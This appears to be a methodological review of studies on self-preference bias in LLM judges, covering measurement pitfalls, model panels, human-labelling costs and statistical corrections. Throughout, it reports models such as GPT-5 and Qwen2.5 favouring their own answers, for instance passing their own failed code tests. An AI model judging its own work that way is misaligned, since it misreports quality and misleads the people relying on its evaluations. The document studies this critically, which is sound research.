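|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 84.1% | 73.5% |
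| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Programming | 81.0% | 44.1% |

So most of these models' preference for their own answers was correct, but they often chose their own answers even when those were wrong. Both results can hold because wrong answers were rare. If a model is right in 97 of 100 such pairs and always picks itself, its legitimate share is 97% and its harmful rate is 100%. A high legitimate share therefore shows that the model is good at mathematics, but it is weak evidence of how well the model judges answers.

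The same problem affects the finding that better writers are better judges. The correlation between the two abilities ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across tasks. But every pair that a model judged included its own answer, so a strong model that always chose its own answer would also have scored well as a judge.

The harmful rate is more informative, but for strong models it is based on few cases. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% in mathematics is an average over the seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, but those five can have beaten it on very few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 cases in which this model was wrong.

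The harmful rate tended to rise with ability in mathematics and on MMLU. Wei-Lin Chen's team sees this as a sign of overconfidence in strong models. However, strong models mainly get hard questions wrong, and a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. Checking its judgments against an answer key cannot distinguish this inability from self-preference.

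### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues studied judges that use a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Twelve models from five families served as both writers and judges. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the criteria were 5,685 tests for 177 problems. The judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test, and the correct verdict came from running the program.

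The team looked only at tests that a program had failed and counted how often the judge marked them as passed. They divided the rate for the judge's own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20, by far the highest:

| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Others' failures marked as passed | Ratio | Difference (points) |
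|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku overlooked their own failures equally often. GPT-5's ratio is much higher because it overlooked only 1.9% of the failures in other models' programs. When that rate is so low, the ratio is large and a small change in the rate can alter it substantially. At 2.9%, GPT-5's ratio would have been 13.

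The ratio also doesn't show how much a score changes. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, which adds about 2 percentage points to its pass rate across 5,685 tests.

The published 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal's team calculated it by resampling individual tests, but tests of the same program are not independent. A judge that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one will mark many of its tests as passed. There were about 32 tests per problem, so the 337 failures could have come from just over ten programs.

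GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot than other models'. The team therefore compared failures on the 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed. GPT-5 overlooked its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude's (interval 3.1 to 12.8). Its self-preference bias in judging code therefore looks real, but a factor of 20 overstates it. On IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.47. That ratio is based on 7 overlooked failures out of 32 and is compatible with no bias.

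No program can check most of the criteria in HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations on which physicians often disagreed. Pombal's team therefore used the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, as the reference. For every pair of judge and writer, they calculated the difference between the judge's score and the panel's, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own responses by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6.

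Part of Gemma's 10.9 points is probably unrelated to authorship. Six other open models also overrated its answers, by 3.1 to 4.9 points, and the same six underrated GPT-5's by 3.3 to 8.1. These judges seem to separate good answers from bad ones less sharply than the panel does, and subtracting an average does not correct for that. GPT-5's bonus would not have changed its rank, because the panel already put it 8 points ahead of the next model, but a bonus of that size could change the order of models with closer scores.

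The measured bias also depended on which models were on the panel. GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, had a ratio of 1.00 on HealthBench, which suggests no bias, but it was also one of the five models on the panel. Leaving the judge's own model family out of the panel raised its ratio to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67.

### Panels of outside models

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues used the majority vote of a panel of three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was a tested judge. Some tested judges were still related to a panel member, since Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. The paper measures a judge's bias as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. This method suits open-ended requests, which have no answer key, and lets researchers label thousands of pairs, but it assumes that each panel member's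 biases are small or that they cancel out.

A majority vote does not cancel out errors that its members share. Pombal and colleagues looked for shared errors in the LiveCodeBench tests that every model's program had failed. The right verdict on these was always "failed", so any agreement between judges beyond chance had to come from making the same mistakes. Five leading judges did agree more than chance predicts, with an alpha of 0.15. A majority vote of five models, including GPT-5, also overlooked GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as unrelated models' failures. This is much better than GPT-5 judging alone, but a researcher who used that vote as the reference would still credit GPT-5 with too many passes.

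Zhi-Yuan Chen's team checked their panel against people. Human annotators compared answers by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to 100 requests and preferred the larger model's answer in 63%. The panel preferred it in 66%. On individual requests, though, the panel and the annotators agreed only 74% of the time. If nobody called a tie, the figures imply roughly this:

| | Panel picks 70B | Panel picks 8B | Total |
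|---|---|---|---|
| People pick 70B | 51.5 | 11.5 | 63 |
| People pick 8B | 14.5 | 22.5 | 37 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

(The halves appear because the three published percentages cannot all be exact counts out of 100.)

The totals, 66 for the panel and 63 for the people, are close because the disagreements run in both directions and mostly cancel out. In 14.5 cases only the panel preferred the larger model, and in 11.5 only the people did. The same totals would be possible if the two sides agreed on just 29 requests, and two sides that picked at random at these rates would agree on about 54.

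The effect of the 26 disagreements depends on the measure. Suppose Llama 8B acted as judge and gave the same verdicts as the human annotators. Comparing win rates would show a bias of 3 points, since the judge would pick its own answer 37 times and the panel picks that answer 34 times. But comparing individual verdicts would show an apparent harmful rate of 22%, since the judge would pick 14.5 of the 66 Llama 8B answers that the panel rejected.

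The agreement in totals is also uncertain, because with 26 disagreements in 100 requests, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The team reported biases of only 2 to 5 points for several of its larger judges, so a check of this size cannot show that the panel is accurate enough to measure them. The two Llama models also differ a good deal in ability, and the panel may agree with people less often when the answers are closer in quality.

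### Answers of equal quality

A fair judge should pick each of two equally good answers about half the time, so researchers can test a judge on such pairs without human preference labels. Yang and colleagues built a measure on this idea that costs far less than human annotation. To find equally good answers, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. They averaged the two scores and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal.

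Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. A win counted only if the judge picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, the judge compared pairs of other models' answers from the same narrow band of quality, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The bias is the rate of wins for the judge's own answers minus the rate of wins for the targets. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

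The band is narrow compared with the error in the scores. The two graders differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the width of the band. Some "equal" pairs must therefore differ noticeably in quality, and the difference will tend to favour the stronger writer. If a good model and a weak one receive the same score for an answer, the good model is more likely to have been unlucky. By the reasoning used earlier for noisy human scores, the expected difference in true quality is

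(1 − r)D,

where D is the good model's average lead and r is the reliability of the averaged scores. The correlation between the graders was 0.66, which gives an r of about 0.79 for their mean. A model with a lead of 1 point would then be about 0.2 points better in pairs that look equal. This is a modest error, and it cannot explain the main results, since several strong writers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a negative bias.

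A more serious weakness of the baseline is that subtracting it cannot remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang's team says it does. The baseline includes each pair of answers by other models, X and Y, twice, once with X as the target and once with Y. If the judge picks X in both orders, the pair adds a win for X and a loss for Y. Whatever style the judge prefers, the baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the order changes. LongCat's 0.434 shows only that it was consistent on about 87% of pairs.

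Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest answers. It would pick its own answer every time, so with a baseline of 0.5 its measured bias would be 0.5, even if authorship had no effect on its choices. A judge with the same preference that wrote the shortest answers would score −0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative value may mean only that its answers lacked something it rewards as a judge. Comparing its choices with other judges' choices on the same pairs would help to distinguish this from a bias against its own answers.

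Gemini, used as a grader, could also overrate answers from the two Gemma judges, since all three models come from Google. If it did, the answers matched with Gemma's would actually be better than Gemma's, and the biases measured for the Gemma judges (0.15 and 0.18) would be too low.

The team checked the 0.25-point rule against the judgments of the three experts who had sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. The rule and the experts' groups agreed on whether two answers were equal for 79.8% of pairs. This was a demanding test because the team had deliberately chosen answers with close scores. But raw agreement can be misleadingly high here too, since two methods that each called 80% of pairs unequal at random would agree on 68%.

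### Going back to people

These checks are somewhat circular. Researchers use model panels and graders because human labels are expensive and unreliable, then cite agreement with human labels as evidence that the models can be trusted. When the two disagree, the comparison cannot show which is wrong. The 26 requests on which Zhi-Yuan Chen's panel and annotators differed may include errors by the panel, errors by the annotators and differences in taste.

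A small human sample can still be useful if people label it more carefully than they could label the full dataset. The three experts' groupings come closer to such careful labelling than a single verdict per pair would. For self-preference, however, the most important question is whether the panel's errors favour particular writers. To find out, researchers would need careful human labels for each tested judge's own answers, not just for one convenient pair of models.

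Answer keys and automatic tests avoid the circularity, but they don't cover matters of taste, such as whether a story is moving or a reply is kind. Wei-Lin Chen's team expects self-preference to carry over to such tasks because it results from how a model was built and trained, and because subjective tasks often contain checkable parts, such as the facts in a persuasive essay. This is a reasonable argument that the bias exists in subjective tasks, but it doesn't indicate how large the bias is.

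The evidence from Pombal and colleagues is mixed. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger in conversations about communication, with an odds ratio of 6.5, though the interval is about 1.1 to 38. But judges showed no more self-preference on criteria about communication quality than on criteria about accuracy. Both results also depend on using the model panel as the reference.

### Comparing a judge's own errors with other models' errors

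Even perfect labels cannot show whether a judge picks its own wrong answer out of favouritism or because it cannot detect the error. Roytburg and colleagues use the rate at which the judge picks other models' inferior answers as a baseline, which helps to separate the two causes.

The comparison changes the picture for judges of different sizes. Using his team's panel, Zhi-Yuan Chen had found a bias of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one, and had concluded that larger models are less biased. Roytburg's team reused the panel's labels for Qwen judges facing Llama 3.1 70B:

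| Qwen2.5 judge (parameters) | Picks own inferior answer | Picks another model's inferior answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was guessing. A judge that guesses picks its own output half the time, so if the panel picks that model's output about 8% of the time, the judge will appear to have a self-preference bias of 42 points. The larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, but a greater share of their mistakes favoured their own outputs. With this baseline, self-preference bias increases with model size.

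Roytburg and colleagues report in their abstract that 51% of "examples" in earlier findings remain statistically significant. These examples are combinations of a judge and a dataset, not individual verdicts. In the paper's main results, 28 of 54 combinations (52%) stay significantly above the baseline, compared with about three expected by chance alone.

Roytburg and colleagues give the other figure, 89.6%, three different meanings. In the abstract, it seems to be the share of all self-preference covered by the significant results. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference attributed to the judges' uncertainty. In a summary for non-specialists, it is the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference. The results support the introduction's version. For each combination, the team calculated the percentage by which subtracting the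 baseline reduced the rate of picking the judge's own inferior answer. Excluding the news summaries, these reductions average 89.6%.

Across the same 50 combinations, judges picked their own inferior answers 39% of the time on average, about 5 points more often than they picked other models' inferior answers. The 39% includes ordinary mistakes as well as bias, because any judge that makes mistakes will sometimes pick its own wrong answer. A nine-tenths reduction therefore does not mean that nine-tenths of the self-preference bias was imaginary. A judge with an ordinary error rate of 30% and a real bias of 5 points would show a reduction of 86%, from 35% to 5%.

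Pombal's team compared the same two kinds of rate, but divided one by the other instead of subtracting. For Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers in mathematics, the ratio is about 1.6, and subtracting the baseline removes 63% of the measured self-preference. For GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, subtraction would remove only 5%. Reporting both underlying rates would avoid much of the confusion.

The baseline also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict. Wei-Lin Chen's team had found that this cut Qwen2.5-14B's harmful rate in mathematics from 59.5% to 27.0%. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline, the same model's excess was −2.8 points without reasoning and 18.4 points with it, though the −2.8 figure rests on only 28 wrong answers. Reasoning had inconsistent effects across all models and tasks.

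The method assumes that two answers that lost to the same reference answer are equally bad, but in mathematics one may contain a subtle slip while the other is nonsense. Roytburg's team therefore also ran a stricter comparison, using only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar though less precise. Overall, the judges and the models that stood in for them had similar win rates, with a correlation of 0.85.

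The assumption is weakest for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues studied. With the new baseline, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries, which would reverse the original finding. But the models standing in for GPT-4 (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) were all newer, so their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-5 decided which summaries lost, using instructions that the team had tuned on a small set of human judgments. Roytburg and colleagues recommend that future studies use human labels for subjective tasks like this one.

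## What human labels cost and how many are needed

Having models grade answers usually costs a small fraction of what people would charge. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers ($63.34 for GPT-5 and $14.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). They estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three annotators per answer, two to three minutes per score (200–300 hours in total) and $25 an hour. Both figures cover only the scoring used to find equally good answers. They leave out the thousands of comparisons that the 20 tested models then made and the time of the three experts who checked the method.

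### What raters charge

Crowdworkers are cheap when the task is short. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on Prolific labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, or about 8 cents each. At their rate of £9 (about $12) an hour, that pays for roughly 25 seconds per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled comments for about a tenth of a cent each. Comparing two long answers takes minutes, so hourly pay is a better guide to the cost of preference labels than the price per label in another task.

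The savings over human labels can be much smaller with an expensive model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), labels from three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example, while GPT-5.2 Pro would cost an estimated $0.36 or so. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent.

Unreliable workers raise the cost of usable labels. The crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but everyone had to be paid and only some of the answers were kept, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75.

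Expert pay varies so widely that knowing a study used expert labels gives little idea of what it spent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid US physicians $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 for each pair of answers. Each pair took about half an hour, so they earned about $8 an hour, less than the Prolific workers. *LexPilot* (2026) paid legal experts with master's degrees $15 an hour and undergraduates $7. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

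Expert time can take up most of a budget even when models do nearly all the grading. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, physicians received about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of writing and reviewing 80 cases. The commercial models cost $60 in total, of which $28.70 went to 30,780 grading decisions.

### Why self-preference takes so many labels

A study of self-preference learns most from the pairs in which people prefer the other model's answer, and a strong model rarely loses. In the data that Wataoka and colleagues used, GPT-4's answer lost only 278 of 2,238 votes. GPT-4 agreed with 118 of those 278, a rate of 0.425. The margins of error below are new calculations from their counts, and they treat the votes as independent:

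1.96 × √(0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 278) ≈ 0.06.

The rate for the 1,960 votes in GPT-4's favour has a margin of only 0.01, so nearly all the uncertainty in the bias of 0.52 comes from the 278 losses. Halving the margin on the bias to 0.03 takes about 1,100 losses, four times as many. If GPT-4 keeps losing equally often, that means labelling about 9,000 pairs.

The students who rechecked arena battles for Chiang's team took three to five minutes per pair. At that speed, 9,000 pairs take 450–750 hours:

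| Raters | Pay per hour | Cost of 9,000 pairs, one label each |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | $12 | $5,400–9,000 |
| Annotators at the rate Yang's team assumed | $25 | $11,250–18,750 |
| Physicians outside the US | $125 | $56,250–93,750 |
| US physicians | $200 | $90,000–150,000 |

Choosing stronger rivals is a cheaper way to get more losses. Against models that beat GPT-4 half the time, about 2,200 pairs would yield 1,100 losses, but the result would apply only to GPT-4's behaviour against close competitors.

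Comparing win rates needs fewer labels than comparing agreement on wins and losses. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 2.3 points higher than the voters did, and the margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points. Like the other margins here, this one accounts only for chance in which pairs the study included, not for mistakes by the voters.

### More pairs or more raters per pair

With a fixed budget, researchers can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. Suppose the budget is B labels, with K labels per pair. Let V be the variance in quality between pairs and E the variance of a single rater's error. The variance of the average label is then

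(KV + E) ÷ B,

if raters' errors are independent. This is smallest when K is 1, so for an average such as a win rate, it is best to label each pair once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same in machine translation, where rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, by contrast, that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a simulated comparison between two models more reproducible for the same total budget. The two results are compatible because the best split between items and raters depends on what the study measures. Extra raters do little to improve an average, but they help when the measure depends on getting each item's label right or on how raters' opinions are spread.

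Wataoka's measure depends on getting each label right. In the earlier scenario, GPT-4 is unbiased and voters are wrong 7.7% of the time. With 6,714 votes, a researcher could label 6,714 pairs once each and get a false bias of 0.52, with a margin of about 0.03. Labelling 2,238 pairs three times each would be less precise, with a margin of about 0.07, but would reduce the false bias to 0.20.

Researchers could save more by collecting extra labels only for the losses. In the same scenario, experts who recheck the 278 lost pairs would overturn more than half of the votes, and GPT-4 would agree with about 95% of the losses they confirm. If the voters had made no mistakes, the experts would confirm every loss, and GPT-4 would agree with only 42% of them, so the recheck clearly separates the two explanations. It takes 14–23 hours, or at most about $4,600 at $200 an hour. The experts should also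 see some pairs that GPT-4 won, so that they can't guess how the vote went. If voters and GPT-4 tend to miss the same flaws, the confirmed losses will be mostly easy cases, and GPT-4 will look fairer than it is.

The number of labelers matters as well as the number of labels. If one person labels 500 pairs and prefers long answers, that preference affects all 500. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items increased the budget needed for a significant result. For one error measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

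### Using a few human labels to correct many model labels

Researchers can pay people to label only a random sample, see how the judge errs on it, and use those errors to adjust the judge's verdicts on the rest. The two main methods differ in how they make the adjustment.

One method uses the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies to the judge the same formula that corrected the arena votes for human error:

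θ = (m − f) ÷ (s − f).

Here θ is the share of pairs in which people would prefer the judge's own answer, and m is the share in which the judge picks it. The human-labeled sample gives s, how often the judge picks its own answer when people prefer it, and f, how often the judge does so when they prefer the other answer.

The other method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result and adjusts it:

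θ = h + λ(m − m₀).

h is the share of labelled pairs in which people prefer the judge's answer, m₀ is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, and m is the share of unlabelled pairs in which it does so. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) adapted the method to model evaluation, including comparisons like those on Chatbot Arena.

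Suppose people label 200 pairs and prefer the judge's answer in 120. The judge picks its own answer in 110 of those 120 and in 30 of the other 80, so s = 0.917, f = 0.375 and m₀ = 0.70. In 10,000 further pairs, which nobody labels, it picks its own answer 68% of the time:

| Method | Estimated human win rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 68.0% | 0.9 |
| 200 human labels alone | 60.0% | 6.8 |
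| Error-rate correction | 56.3% | 10.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 58.0% | 6.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.62 | 58.8% | 5.6 |

The judge's own figure has the smallest margin of error, but it measures the judge's preference rather than people's. Correcting it for the judge's error rates gives a larger margin than using the human labels alone, because dividing by s − f (0.54 here) magnifies the uncertainty. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ makes the estimate from 200 human labels about as precise as one from 300 labels without the judge.

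The gain is smaller for measuring the bias itself. In the 200 labelled pairs, the judge picked its own answer 140 times and people picked that answer 120 times, so the simplest estimate of the judge's excess is 10 points, with a margin of 6.0. Adding the 10,000 unlabelled pairs narrows the margin only to 5.5, about the same as having people label 240 pairs. The gain is limited because the bias depends on how the judge's verdicts differ from people's, and the unlabelled pairs have only the judge's verdicts.

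### How much a judge can save

Real judges often save fewer human labels than the example suggests. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in about 55,000 arena comparisons. If the humans and GPT-5.2 each chose the first answer half the time and there were no ties, adding its verdicts to 200 human labels would give about the same precision as 230 human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on arena data and found that, with its correction, none would give more precise estimates than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval.

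In an example from the same paper, about 200 human labels narrow the confidence interval to less than 0.1 wide, but this case is unusually easy. The judge accepts 30% of answers, the same share it would accept if every answer were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore 0, and the interval is shorter because it is cut off at 0. If the judge accepted 50% of answers, the paper's formula would give an interval about 0.21 wide with 200 labels.

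Choi and colleagues compared using a model judge, with a correction for its error rates, to having humans check answers directly. Across 56 combinations of a judge and a tested model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six. It never did so on a benchmark with images. Even in the six MMLU-Pro cases, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. A judge with high accuracy could still increase the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, compared with about 81% for accepting every answer, and using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking.

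Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A model judging its own answers probably meets this condition, unless it is better at judging than at answering. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

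Much of the available saving comes from choosing which pairs people label. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted items into ten groups by the judge's score, had people label the same proportion of each group, and averaged the human labels. On three preference datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, correcting these averages with the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

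Labelling fewer of the items on which the judge is confident is riskier. Liu and colleagues found that it can increase the error when people's verdicts on those items vary. A self-preferring judge may be most confident on the items where people disagree with it. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a related problem in estimating GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1 from arena votes, which arose because the judge's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

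### When the judge's errors differ between models

Sharing one set of error rates between models saves labels, but it assumes that the judge errs equally often on each model's answers. Self-preference bias breaks this assumption by definition. Suppose the judge and a rival each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of all correct answers, but 40% of its own wrong answers and only 20% of the rival's. It therefore accepts 70% of its own answers and 62% of the rival's, a false lead of 8 points. If a researcher estimates f, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, from both models' answers together, the estimate is 0.30. The formula then gives the judge 66.7% and the rival 53.3%, so the correction increases the false lead to 13 points. With separate error rates, the formula gives both models the correct 60%.

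*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows this happening with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges separated Qwen's right and wrong answers much better than Gemma's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 with the other. Estimating the error rates separately for each model made the intervals too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

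The paper recommends labeling a separate sample for each model, which doubles the cost of comparing two models. It also recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference suggests that the models shouldn't share a correction, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still showed Gemma clearly behind when the models were almost tied. Shen and colleagues offer a version of their method that estimates error rates separately for different groups of answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves errors that vary with the input to future work.

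*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends labelling a separate random sample for each condition. In a self-preference study, that means one sample of the judge's own outputs and one of each rival's. When the models answer the same questions, people should label every model's answers to the sampled questions. Researchers should also avoid adjusting the judge's prompt on the labelled sample, because the judge's errors would look smaller on that sample than they are elsewhere.

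Arawjo constructs an example in which a judge favors long answers and a new prompt makes answers shorter but better. The judge's scores agree closely with human ones, yet they show no improvement from the new prompt (−0.08 points out of 25). Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per version shows a gain of 1.43 points.

He recommends at least 30 labels per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. These numbers are enough to run the correction, but not to measure a small bias. If a judge disagreed with people on 12% of pairs, as GPT-4 did in the arena data, 30 labelled pairs would measure its excess win rate only to within about 12 points. Measuring it to within 2 points would take about 1,150 pairs.
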